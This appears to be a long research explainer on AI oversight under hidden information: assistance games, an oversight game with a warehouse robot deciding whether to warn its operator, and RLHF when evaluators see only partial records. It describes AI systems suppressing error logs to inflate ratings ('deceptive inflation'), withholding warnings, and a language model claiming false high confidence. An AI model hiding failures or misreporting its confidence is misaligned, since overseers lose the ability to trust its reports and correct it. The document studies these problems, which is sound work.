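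In their example, a user has to run a command with one of two flags. The worse flag is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The AI can show her the manual page, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which indicates only which flag is better. With the summary, she compares an expected value of 4 with 0. At β = 1, she picks the wrong flag 1.8% of the time and earns 3.93 on average. With the manual, she picks the wrong flag less than 0.1% of the time when the better flag is worth 7, but 27% of the time when it is worth 1. She then earns 3.86 on average, so she does better if the AI shows her the summary.

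Length plays no part in the calculation, although Emmons and colleagues say that a long manual page is easier to misread. The user learns which flag is better from either the manual or the summary. She errs more with the manual only because she sometimes learns from it that the difference is small. People who know which option is better may not behave this way. A model of someone overloaded by a long document would need to represent the effort of reading, and it might also favour the summary.

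Whether extra information helps the user also depends on β. At β = 1/2, the same user earns more with the manual (3.71) than without it (3.52). In general, extra information doesn't hurt a human whose choices are close to random. If it reveals only how much better the best option is, it hurts her slightly once β is high enough, though the loss shrinks towards zero as her mistakes disappear. A channel for sharing private information can't remove the assistant's incentive to withhold information here, because there is no private information to share.

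### How much to hide

Emmons and colleagues simulated a shopping game to measure the trade-off between passing on the AI's information and destroying the human's. The game has five products, each worth the sum of two attributes drawn at random between 0 and 1. The human sees the first attribute of every product that the AI leaves visible. The AI sees the second attribute of some products. It hides a fixed number of products, choosing those with the lowest second attribute and counting any it can't see as 0.5. The human then picks a visible product by the Boltzmann rule, using only the first attribute. They averaged the results for each setting over 30,000 trials.

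They first varied β, with the AI seeing two of the second attributes. When the human chose almost at random, the AI did best by hiding four products, which made the choice for her. With a more rational human, hiding too many products kept her from using what she knew. In the flag example, by contrast, a more rational human gave the AI more reason to withhold. The results differ because hiding products lets the AI choose for a poor decision-maker, while the summary in the flag example leaves the choice to her.

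They then varied how many second attributes the AI could see, from none to five. With none, each additional hidden product lowered the payoff. The more the AI could see, the more it gained from hiding. The pattern is easy to check for a human who always picks the best first attribute she can see, because the expected payoffs then have exact values:

| Products hidden | AI sees no second attributes | AI sees two | AI sees all five |
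|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.33 |

So the best number to hide rises from none to one, and then to two or three. The size of the effect depends on the AI having no other way to communicate. If the AI could tell the human the second attributes and she added them to the first, she would always find the best product, and hiding would not help.

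### Finding the optimal pair

The examples are small enough to solve by hand, but the general problem is hard. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, studied two agents with a shared reward and separate observations, which is computationally the same problem. They proved that deciding whether the agents can reach a given expected reward in a limited number of steps is NEXP-complete. This means no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time, and the worst cases probably take doubly exponential time.

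The proof uses a tiling puzzle. The environment shows each agent a position on an enormous grid, and each must name a tile for its position without knowing the other's position. The agents are certain to avoid a penalty only if their answers always fit together, which requires both to use the same valid tiling of the whole grid. Finding the agents' best plan is therefore at least as hard as finding the tiling.

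If the human and the AI share all their information, they face a single-agent planning problem, which is probably easier though still hard. Emmons and colleagues count this as another argument for communication. Most progress on solving assistance games has been on those where only the human has private information. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated games of this kind. Over many rounds, the human and the assistant approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward of the best fixed pair of policies. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identified a class of games that can be solved exactly because the human's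 first informative move reveals her goal. These results don't cover an assistant that filters a list using its own knowledge.

However, such an assistant may not need a full solution. The AI may find it difficult to work out which CUDA versions are compatible, but once it has, it can easily infer that deleting the incompatible ones would help.

### Whether she can still trust her beliefs

A human who knows the game and the AI's policy can keep her beliefs calibrated even when the AI interferes with her observations. In the proof by Emmons and colleagues, she treats the AI as part of her environment, expands the state to include everything the AI has seen and done, and updates by Bayes' rule. The proof needs no special case for interfering actions.

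Suppose an installation works half the time, and the AI blanks out every failure message and one success message in four. The probability that a blank screen means failure is then

(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4) = 80%.

A user who knows the AI's policy will believe exactly that. One who thinks the blanks come from a random logging fault will stay at 50%. The interference makes the first user less certain, but her beliefs are still accurate, which is why Emmons and colleagues avoid calling it deception.

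A second result covers an AI whose policy changes between rounds, as it does in training. The human then needs to know the game, the AI's starting policy and its update rule. She applies the rule to get each new policy and proceeds as before.

In principle, the developers of a neural network meet these conditions, since they have its initial parameters and the training algorithm. But for a large network, applying the update rule means running the training, so they don't have the new policy until training is done, and then only as a list of parameters. To interpret a blank screen, an overseer needs to know how likely the network was to blank the screen in each situation she can't see, but she can test it in only some of them. The proofs assume that she can do the whole calculation, so they leave out any advantage the AI has from computing more than she can.

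Researchers can predict some effects of training without this calculation. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five language models on bad answers in one area, such as unsafe medical advice, and measured how often the same fault appeared in others, such as advice on home repairs. After a standard transformation, the rates in the trained area and in other areas lay close to a line that was roughly the same across models. When they used the line to predict rates for a model they had left out, the median R² (where 1 is a perfect fit) was 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe answers. The line also predicts only overall rates, while an overseer updating on a blank screen needs to know what the AI does in particular circumstances.

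Predicting the effects of training before any training is harder still. The method in *From Data to Behavior* (2026) correctly predicted that one unintended behaviour would increase, but it predicted a rate of 23% after training and the actual rate was 63%. A change may also not show until later. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) shows that training on documents can link two behaviours in a model so that later training on one brings out the other. In a deliberately artificial demonstration, *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows that training can change which of several policies a model expresses while leaving the policies intact. An overseer who had seen only the expressed policy would have little basis for predicting the others.

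Most users know neither the starting policy nor the update rule, so they would need a calibrated prior over what the AI might do. In practice, they see a few answers and generalize. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) models this process and shows that a system that is more accurate on every question can still produce more errors in use, if its answers lead people to rely on it for the questions it gets wrong.

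## A supervisor who cannot judge the proposal she is asked to approve

A supervisor may be able to stop an AI but unable to tell when she should. A manager with no technical background can reject a coding agent's plan to rewrite the login system, but she can't see the bug that the plan would expose. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, by Yunjin Tong, models this situation as one in which the human privately knows what she values and the AI privately knows whether its proposal is sound.

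Tong takes the players' moves from *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), a model in which neither side has private information. It puts a control layer around a trained AI whose policy stays fixed. The AI proposes an action, and the layer chooses either to "play" (act on the proposal) or to "ask". At the same time, the human chooses to "trust" or to "oversee". If the AI asks and she oversees, she can replace the action or shut the AI down. In every other case the proposal goes ahead. Overman and Bayati prove that if the AI gains by playing instead of asking in some state, the human doesn't lose by it. The proof requires the game to be a potential game, in which a single function gives exactly how much either player gains by changing their own policy. It also requires that the part of the human's payoff outside this function not fall when the AI asks less, so she can't value being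 asked for its own sake. Both conditions hold if the human and the AI receive the same reward, but the guarantee is then trivial, because whatever benefits one benefits the other.

### The damaged shelf

In Tong's main example, a warehouse robot proposes to take an item from a high shelf with a fast, long-reach grasp. Its sensors show whether the shelf is damaged. The floor operator can't read them, and puts the chance of damage at 0.30. She does know how much each outcome is worth to her:

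| Outcome | Value to the operator | Probability if damaged | Probability if sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack topples and blocks the aisle | −1000 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Item drops | −700 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Normal pick, rack unstable later | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Pick 30% faster | +500 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Faster pick, item slightly misaligned | +200 | 0 | 0.15 |

The grasp is therefore worth 0.7 × (−1000) + 0.2 × (−700) = −840 on average if the shelf is damaged, and 0.8 × 500 + 0.15 × 200 = 430 if it is sound. The robot doesn't know the operator's values. It assigns equal probability to her having the values in the table and to her wanting the grasp to go ahead even from a damaged shelf, perhaps because everything on the rack is scrap. The robot and the operator share a payoff. Asking her lowers it by 100, and overseeing doesn't change it. If she oversees, she can only accept the grasp or stop it, and stopping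 it is worth 0.

Suppose she has the values in the table and draws no conclusion from being asked, like the simpler of the two humans that Garber and colleagues studied. She expects the grasp to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, which is better than 0, so she would approve it. Asking her would cost 100 and change nothing, so the robot doesn't ask. The robot goes ahead even if the shelf is damaged, in which case she loses 840 on average.

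She would behave differently if she thought damage slightly more likely. When the probability of damage is q, she expects 430(1 − q) − 840q from the grasp, which is negative if q exceeds 430/1270, or about 0.34. Her estimate of q is 0.30.

The supervisor does far better just above the threshold than just below it, even though the warehouse is slightly more dangerous, because above it she is willing to step in. At q = 0.33, she trusts the robot and expects a payoff of 11. At q = 0.34, she would stop any grasp the robot asked about, so it would ask only about damaged shelves. Her expected payoff would then be 0.66 × 430 − 0.34 × 100, or about 250.

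### Asking as a warning

Now suppose both understand that the robot asks only if the shelf is damaged. The operator can then infer from a question that there is damage, and if she has the values in the table, she stops the grasp whatever she believed before. Asking always loses 100, but it also saves 840 if she has those values, which has probability b. Asking is therefore worthwhile if b is above 100/840, or about 0.12. Here b is 0.5, so the robot should ask.

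This understanding raises her expected payoff by 222, from 49 to 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 100 = 271. An operator who wants the grasp to go ahead regardless loses 30, because the robot still asks her about damaged shelves and asking lowers the payoff. The average gain over the two kinds of operator is 96.

The prior probability of damage does not affect whether the robot should ask. Asking carries a penalty only when the shelf is damaged, which is also the only time it helps, so the probability of damage multiplies both equally. If only 1% of shelves were damaged, the average gain would fall to 3.2, but the robot should still ask about the damaged ones.

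The two rules differ whenever b is above 0.12 and q is at most 0.34. Tong describes this region as one of avoidable harm. The robot knows about the danger and the operator may well want to stop the grasp, but it goes ahead because she wouldn't treat a question as a warning. A low chance of damage puts the operator in this region, so the failure affects people who supervise mostly safe equipment.

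An operator can reasonably treat questions as routine when most of them are. If the robot asked about every grasp, a question would carry no information. The operator would still put the chance of damage at 0.30 and let the grasp go ahead, and each question would waste 100. Coding agents that request permission for command after command put their users in a similar position. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so this doesn't prove that users are careless, and Anthropic was arguing for fewer prompts. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* also describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Hyrax, a technology blog, reports a test in which people stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, with the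 rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Tong's model leaves out this fatigue, since it deducts 100 for each question however many came before.

Tong suggests designing the interface so that questions are rare or the supervisor can recognize them as warnings. A robot that can write could also tell the operator that the shelf is about to collapse. She could act on that without understanding shelf brackets, provided she believed it.

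### Finding out over time

Tong also studies a repeated version of the game. The robot's private information and the operator's values stay the same across rounds, and no action changes the physical situation in later rounds. The rounds are linked only by what the two parties learn, which is why the model is called a contextual bandit and not a full planning problem.

The operator can learn from outcomes even if she keeps ignoring questions. In the warehouse, one grasp is enough. If a stack topples or an item drops, she knows the shelf is damaged, because neither happens with a sound shelf. A normal pick that leaves the rack unstable is twice as likely with a damaged shelf as with a sound one, so even that raises her estimate of damage from 0.30 to 0.46, well above 0.34. She loses 840 on average by learning this way.

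Learning takes longer when damaged and sound shelves produce similar outcomes. Tong proves a bound on the expected time when every outcome possible with one kind of shelf is also possible with the other. The warehouse example doesn't meet this condition, but a slightly changed version does. Suppose a serious accident happens in 20% of grasps from a damaged shelf and 10% of grasps from a sound one. If an accident costs 11,000 and an uneventful grasp earns 1,700, the average value is still −840 for a damaged shelf and 430 for a sound one.

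The bound uses log-odds, meaning the logarithm of the probability of damage divided by the probability that the shelf is sound. Each observation adds a fixed amount to the operator's log-odds or subtracts one:

- To get from 0.30 to her threshold, she has to move up by L = ln(430/840) − ln(0.3/0.7), or about 0.18.
- An accident moves her up by M = ln 2, or about 0.69.
- An uneventful pick moves her down by ln(0.9/0.8), or about 0.118.
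- If the shelf is in fact damaged, her average movement per grasp is η = 0.2 × 0.693 − 0.8 × 0.118, or about 0.044.

Her expected total movement equals η times the expected number of grasps. It is more than L and at most L + M, because she stops trusting the robot as soon as she passes the threshold and no single step is larger than M. The expected number of grasps is therefore between L/η and (L + M)/η. Here that range is 4 to 20 and the actual value is about 11, so she loses roughly 9,000 before she begins to oversee.

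The robot can speed this up by asking even when it expects her to let the grasp go ahead. Tong assumes here that she trusts the robot in the round when it first asks, and concludes only afterwards that the shelf is damaged. The first round then costs 840 for the grasp and 100 for the question. Each later round costs only 100, because the robot asks and she stops the grasp. Over eleven rounds the total is 1,940 instead of roughly 9,000. With the original outcomes, the early question would be a waste, because she would learn about the damage from the first grasp anyway.

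Since the robot doesn't know her values, it may also give up some payoff to warn someone who doesn't mind. Tong shows that asking in every round beats never asking if b is above 0.12/γ, where γ < 1 is the weight the pair gives to a payoff one round later. The threshold is higher than in the one-round game because the first question reduces the payoff immediately, while the benefit begins a round later. Tong leaves open when signalling does better than letting the operator learn from outcomes, and how best to combine the two.

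### A different shelf every time

Both solutions require the robot's private information to stay the same from round to round. That may be realistic if the hidden fact is a general fault in the robot's grasp, but it is less so if each rack has its own condition. In that case, an accident at one rack is no evidence about the next, and the operator already knows that 30% of racks are damaged. If she takes in a warning one round late, it is useless because the robot has already moved to another rack.

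In that case the loss of 96 per grasp, compared with credible warnings, continues indefinitely. She might eventually notice that questions tend to come before accidents if the robot asked any, but it doesn't ask because it expects her to ignore them. Either someone has to tell her what a question means, or the robot has to ask questions for a while and accept a loss until she learns.

Tong's robot also knows the condition of the shelf from the start, while coding agents often discover what they don't know as they work. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* on 300 programming and database tasks. They removed or obscured three to five necessary pieces of information in each task and gave the agents a tool for asking a simulated human questions. On the database tasks, the questions from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 covered 61% of the gaps when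 it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had only the task description. A supervisor who wanted all the questions before work began would not get most of the important ones.

### More than two conditions

With only two conditions, the operator can infer from the robot's silence that the shelf is sound, but this fails if there are degrees of damage. Suppose some shelves are merely worn, and a grasp from one of them causes her an average loss of 150. The robot thinks there is an even chance that she would mind, so a warning would prevent an expected loss of 75 but cause a loss of 100. The robot does best to say nothing and let her bear the loss. She can then infer from silence only that any problem is too small to justify a warning, given the robot's guess about her values.

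Tong's general result covers any finite number of conditions and kinds of operator. The best one-round plan specifies which conditions the robot asks about and which operators oversee, and the pair can find it by comparing every combination. Ten conditions and ten kinds of operator already give about a million combinations. The operator has to respond to every question in the same way, since she can't tell which condition prompted it.

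### How accurate the warnings need to be

Tong's robot never misreads its sensors, so every warning is justified. If it sometimes did misread them, warnings under the agreement would be worth having only if about half or more were justified. With the same numbers, a justified warning gains 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320 on average over the two kinds of operator, while a needless one loses 0.5 × 430 + 100 = 315, because it may stop a good grasp. An operator with the values in the table would keep obeying warnings even if the justified share fell below half, since she stops the grasp as long as more than 34% are justified.

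The four leading models that Trinh and colleagues tested in early 2026 both asked needless questions and missed real gaps in their information. Depending on the model and the type of task, 26–57% of their questions concerned a real gap, and they asked about 14–61% of the gaps. On the database tasks, they succeeded 86–91% of the time when they had all the information and 5–39% of the time when they had to ask for it. A needless question has different consequences in these tests than in the warehouse, so the half-justified standard doesn't carry over directly. The missed gaps are more worrying for Tong's protocol, because a supervisor who relies on warnings will take silence to mean that nothing is wrong.

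An AI may fail to ask because it overestimates its chance of being right, or because it acts despite a low estimate. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) separates these causes in eight language models. The models predicted human decisions, such as whether a lender would approve a loan, and then chose whether to act on their prediction or refer the case to a person. If a mistake is four times as bad as a referral, a model should refer the case whenever its chance of being right is below 1 − 1/4 = 75%. When the models weren't told how bad a mistake or a referral was, some tended to act once they were a little over 50% accurate, while others still tended to refer at 90%. The models also overestimated their own accuracy in about two thirds of the conditions tested.

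Training seems to improve a model's decisions more easily than its knowledge of its own accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained one model to work out the expected cost of acting before it chose. When the prompt included the likely accuracy of its prediction, the model made the right choice almost every time. Without that information, it made up a figure and chose correctly about 84% of the time. This is like teaching Tong's robot when to ask without giving it better sensors.

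Overman and Bayati found that training on a shared reward can also produce selective asking. They trained two language models, one playing the AI and the other the human. After training, the AI asked in 99.4% of risky situations and 3.9% of safe ones, and the simulated human learned to oversee in nearly the same situations. This is close to the behaviour that Tong's protocol needs. But a simulated human trained alongside the AI can learn what the AI's questions mean in a way that a new operator can't, and it doesn't get tired of them. According to the public summary of their paper, *The Oversight Game*, people stop giving useful answers if an AI asks too often.

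### If the robot wants something else

The agreement holds even if the robot's and operator's aims differ somewhat. Suppose the robot gets a private bonus k for each grasp it completes, on top of the shared payoff. When the shelf is damaged, asking changes its expected payoff by 0.5 × (840 − k) − 100, so it still warns the operator as long as k is below 640. Above that it keeps quiet, and she can't tell from its silence whether the shelf is damaged or sound.

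Small differences in reward can still add up over a long deployment. Overman and Bayati prove a weaker guarantee for players whose rewards each differ from a common reward by at most κ per step. If the AI switches from asking to acting because this benefits it, the human can lose at most 4κ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, that limit is 400 times the largest private difference allowed in a single step.

A commercial AI might have a large private bonus, because its developer earns money when people use it. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, study an AI that knows its chance of success, reports high or low confidence, and collects a fee whenever the user gives it the task. They prove that always reporting honestly can't be an equilibrium. If the user expected honesty, she would blame a failure on bad luck, so the AI would lose nothing by exaggerating.

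Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the AI's role and told it its true chance of success on each task. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks that it would probably fail. This shows that a model can know its odds and still misreport them, a problem that better self-knowledge wouldn't fix. It doesn't show that deployed systems have this incentive, because the experiment gave it to the model. They calculate that a user who took such reports at face value would lose 68% of what she could have gained from an honest AI. Even if she knew exactly how the model misreported, she could recover less than a third of that loss, because the reports lacked the information she needed.

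## Training on feedback from people who see only part of what happened

Arghal and colleagues gave the model in their experiment a reason to exaggerate. Training can unintentionally give an AI a similar reason if the people who rate its work see only part of that work.

Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Evaluators, who are the overseers here, compare pairs of outputs and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developers use its predictions as the reward for training the language model.

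### What comparisons reveal

Consider an evaluator who sees everything. Call the full sequence of states in one attempt at a task a history, s, and the total reward it earns its return, G(s). The usual model of her choices is the Boltzmann rule from the example with the two flags. She prefers history s to history s′ with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β × [G(s) − G(s′)])).

At β = 1, if one history is worth 2 more to her than another, she chooses it 88% of the time. Developers who observe that rate can infer that the difference is ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. With enough comparisons, they can find the difference in return between any two histories, so they know the return function up to an additive constant. The constant doesn't affect which policy is best, because it adds the same amount to every history. The developers may still be unable to tell which step of a history earned the reward, but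 the best policy depends only on the totals.

This theoretical case for RLHF assumes that the evaluator sees the whole history. Lang and colleagues drop only that assumption.

### What training maximises when the view is partial

In their model, a history s produces a record O(s), and the evaluator sees only the record. She has a belief B(s′ | o), the probability she gives to each history s′ when she sees record o, and she values the record at its expected return under that belief. Her choices therefore reflect

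G_obs(s) = sum over s′ of B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′).

A learning algorithm that assumes she sees everything will mistake G_obs for the true return. It will then train the AI to maximise J_obs, the average of G_obs over the histories that the AI's policy produces. Lang and colleagues rearrange this average to show what it rewards. Let P(s | π) be the probability that policy π produces history s, and let B(s | π) be the probability that the evaluator gives to s on average when π is acting. Then

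J(π) = sum over s of P(s | π) × G(s),

J_obs(π) = sum over s of B(s | π) × G(s).

Both lines use the same values G(s), but the true objective J weights them by what happens, while training weights them by what the evaluator believes happened.

The evaluator's belief stays fixed as the policy changes. If she knew the exact policy and updated perfectly, the two quantities would be equal, just as a user who knows an assistant's policy keeps calibrated beliefs when the assistant blanks her screen. Lang and colleagues call that case unrealistic. Such an evaluator could give correct feedback without looking at any records, because she could calculate what the policy would earn.

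### Hiding a failed installation

In the earlier example of an AI that tries to install CUDA, suppose that a successful installation is now worth 4, a failed one −5 and no attempt 0, and that half of all attempts succeed. The AI can let error messages into the log or suppress them. Suppressing them doesn't change how a success looks, but it makes a failure look exactly like no attempt.

An evaluator who sees a blank record thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance that the AI did nothing. She rates the record 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−5) = −1. She rates a visible failure −5, so hiding the failure raises the AI's rating by 4.

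| Plan | True expected return | Expected return as the evaluator sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | −1 |
| Install, show errors | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Install, hide errors | −1/2 | 3/2 |

The best plan is to do nothing. Training produces an AI that installs and hides its errors.

Making the evaluator more suspicious doesn't solve the problem. If she thinks a blank record means a hidden failure with probability q, she rates doing nothing at −5q and hiding at 2 − 2.5q. As q rises, the rating of doing nothing, the honest plan, falls twice as fast as the rating of hiding, because doing nothing always leaves a blank record and hiding leaves one only half the time. Hiding is the top-rated plan for any q below 1. At q = 1, when she is certain that every blank record means a failure, hiding ties with installing openly, and doing nothing gets −5.

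In the version Lang and colleagues study, hiding errors carries its own penalty, so enough suspicion does make the AI stop hiding them. They trained a small simulated agent against an artificial evaluator, varying the penalty and the evaluator's suspicion, and the agent switched between hiding errors and leaving them visible exactly where the theory predicted.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

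For a history s, the evaluator's overestimation error is the larger of 0 and G_obs(s) − G(s), and her underestimation error is the larger of 0 and G(s) − G_obs(s). A policy's two error scores are the averages of these errors over the histories it produces. In the example, she underestimates doing nothing by 1. She overestimates hiding by 4 in the half of cases where the installation fails, so by 2 on average.

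Lang and colleagues use these scores to define two faults, each relative to a reference policy:

- A policy shows **deceptive inflation** if it has a higher average overestimation error than the reference and a higher J_obs.
- A policy shows **overjustification** if it has a lower average underestimation error than the reference and a lower true return J.

Overjustification can do harm even though it leaves the evaluator better informed. Lang and colleagues give the example of a doctoral student who has an hour a week with an adviser and spends all of it describing last week's work. The adviser learns more about the work, but they have no time left to plan what to do next.

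Their theorem compares a trained policy, which is optimal for J_obs but not for J, with a truly optimal policy that isn't optimal for J_obs. If each history always produces the same record, the trained policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the truly optimal one. The trained policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so its gap J_obs − J is larger. This gap equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error, so the trained policy must have a higher overestimation error or a lower underestimation error. A higher overestimation error, combined with the higher J_obs, is deceptive inflation. A lower underestimation error, combined with the lower J, is overjustification.

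The AI that hides its errors shows both deceptive inflation and overjustification. If it couldn't suppress errors, training would make it install with any errors visible, which is only overjustification. The AI would attempt a job it should have left alone, because the evaluator is suspicious of a blank record even when the AI has hidden nothing. If the evaluator weren't suspicious, hiding errors would be only deceptive inflation.

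The word "deceptive" is debatable here because the definition doesn't require the AI to intend anything or even to represent the evaluator's beliefs. Lang and colleagues defend the word by arguing that the evaluator is misled either way. The definitions also compare two policies, so an auditor can't apply them by checking whether ratings are too high. In some of the paper's examples the evaluator overrates an optimal policy, and in others she underrates a suboptimal one.

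Feedback can also go wrong when the evaluator is trusting. In a second example from Lang and colleagues, the AI should install NumPy, a Python library, and by default the log shows nothing if the installation succeeds. If the evaluator is 90% sure that no output means success, her feedback teaches the AI to skip the installation, and she then overestimates its work by 4.5. If she is only 10% sure, it learns to print a long log that she would rather not read. In both cases, the best plan is to install NumPy with the default log.

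### What no amount of feedback can reveal

Part of the trouble is that the learning algorithm wrongly assumes a full view. Suppose that the developers correct this, and know both what the evaluator sees and what she believes on seeing it. They can write her beliefs as a matrix **B**, with a row for each record and a column for each history. Leaving out successful installations, the CUDA example gives

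| | No attempt | Hidden failure | Visible failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank record | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Record with an error | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying **B** by the list of true returns, (0, −5, −5), gives her ratings of the two records, −1 and −5. Her comparisons reveal these ratings up to a constant. But the returns (−1, −1, −5) and (−2, 3, −5) would give the same ratings. If the developers chose the second of these, the AI would learn that hidden failures are the best outcome. More comparisons can't rule it out, because an evaluator who really had those values would make the same choices.

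The three lists differ by multiples of (1, −4, 0), which **B** turns into zeros. The kernel of a matrix is the set of all lists that it turns into zeros. Feedback cannot reveal a difference in returns that lies in the kernel of **B**.

Some of these differences may be impossible for another reason. Lang and colleagues assume that a return is a sum of rewards for individual states, so histories that share states can't have unrelated returns. Let **Γ** be the matrix that turns rewards for states into returns for histories. Its image is the set of return functions that some assignment of rewards can produce. The theorem is that feedback determines G up to a constant and up to the intersection

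ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**,

which Lang and colleagues call the ambiguity. If the intersection contains only zero, a developer who models the evaluator's beliefs correctly can recover the true return function despite her partial view.

In the NumPy example, no ambiguity remains, because the one difference that feedback would miss can't be written as a sum of rewards for states. In the CUDA example, some ambiguity remains. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the AI suppressed errors, so the developers can learn only an average of the two values from feedback, and they could conclude that succeeding with errors suppressed is very valuable.

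Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four small simulations where ordinary RLHF produced a suboptimal policy. Modelling the evaluator's beliefs led to the optimal policy in three of them. The fourth failed because of the remaining ambiguity, and they attribute one of the successes to luck because the theory predicted ambiguity there too. They also construct a case in which a return function that fits the corrected feedback leads to a worse policy than ordinary RLHF does. The correction is therefore safe only if there is no ambiguity or the developers can choose among the return functions that fit the feedback. Without ambiguity, small errors in **B** cause only small errors in the inferred returns.

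### Modelling beliefs about features

The matrix **B** describes a real evaluator poorly, because she doesn't hold a probability for every possible history behind a log of several thousand lines, and nobody could write those probabilities down. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace histories with features, the higher-level properties she cares about. Each history has each feature to some degree, and its return is the sum of these degrees weighted by how much she values each feature. When she sees a record, she forms a belief about how strongly each feature is present.

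Suppose the evaluator of the installation cares about only two features, "something failed" and "the machine was left alone". Both kinds of failure have the first feature, and not attempting the installation has the second. She assigns these features probabilities (0.2, 0.8) when she sees a blank record and (1, 0) when she sees an error. She rates the blank record 4 higher than the error. This gap must be 0.8 times how much more she values leaving the machine alone than failing, so she values leaving it alone 5 more. This removes the ambiguity, because the developers now know her whole return function up to an additive constant.

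It disappeared because this model treats a hidden failure as exactly as bad as a visible one. If she would mind a hidden failure much more, the developers would reach a definite but wrong answer.

Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if it leaves no ambiguity. This holds whenever the evaluator's beliefs about the records she sees span all the combinations of features that can occur, as (0.2, 0.8) and (1, 0) do here. But developers don't have a list of an evaluator's features, so Lang and Forré look for a model that can replace the true one. A model covers the true one if it can represent every return function and every pattern of feedback that the true one allows. They prove that a model does this if a linear map takes its features to the evaluator's in a way that agrees with her beliefs about each record. A model that covers the true one and is also complete can replace it, even if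 its features differ from the evaluator's.

Meeting one requirement can make the other harder to meet. To be safe, the developers might give hidden and visible failures separate features. This larger model covers the evaluator's own, since adding the two features together recovers her "something failed" feature. But the model is no longer complete, because she sees only two kinds of record and there are now three features to value. The developers could complete it by showing her some hidden failures with the suppressed errors restored. In general, a richer model needs more varied evidence from cases that the evaluator can judge.

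Lang and Forré suggest building a covering model from the internal representations of a large language model. Researchers using sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding interpretable features in a network, have found that linear maps can turn these representations into concepts people recognise. Lang also describes a related idea, in which developers attach a small reward predictor to a pretrained model and train it on the records that evaluators saw. They then apply it to full histories, hoping it generalises from cases where the record was enough. Neither proposal has been tested in experiments so far. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, object that belief models specified by hand don't transfer to open-ended tasks.

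### Experiments with human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of whether RLHF teaches models to mislead people, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They paid 35 experienced readers and 10 students with Python experience to judge output from before and after training, without telling them which was which. The evaluators judged 250 questions for each task, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

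Correctness barely changed after training, but approval rose. The evaluators also approved more wrong answers, measured on questions that the model got wrong both before and after:

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward learned from judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
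| Reading, reward learned from general chat preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. But the model's wrong programs had become harder to read and often passed every test a programmer wrote. On the reading task, the model had become better at inventing or selecting evidence for wrong answers.

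For answers that are either right or wrong, the average overestimation error is the probability that an answer is wrong and the evaluator approves it. Lang and colleagues therefore read the result as an instance of deceptive inflation. If the share of correct answers doesn't change, their theorem predicts that evaluators will approve more wrong answers, reject fewer right ones, or both.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) seriously criticised the experiment. They examined the code and found that the reward model for the reading task never saw the passage. The model being trained saw only the beginning of the passage, which in about 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. It could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and it wasn't penalised for wrong answers. When they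 repeated the training for one of the two reading rewards with full passages and a newer model, Llama 3.1, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the human study. They also found that about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task were cut short, but they write in a longer version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect in that task.

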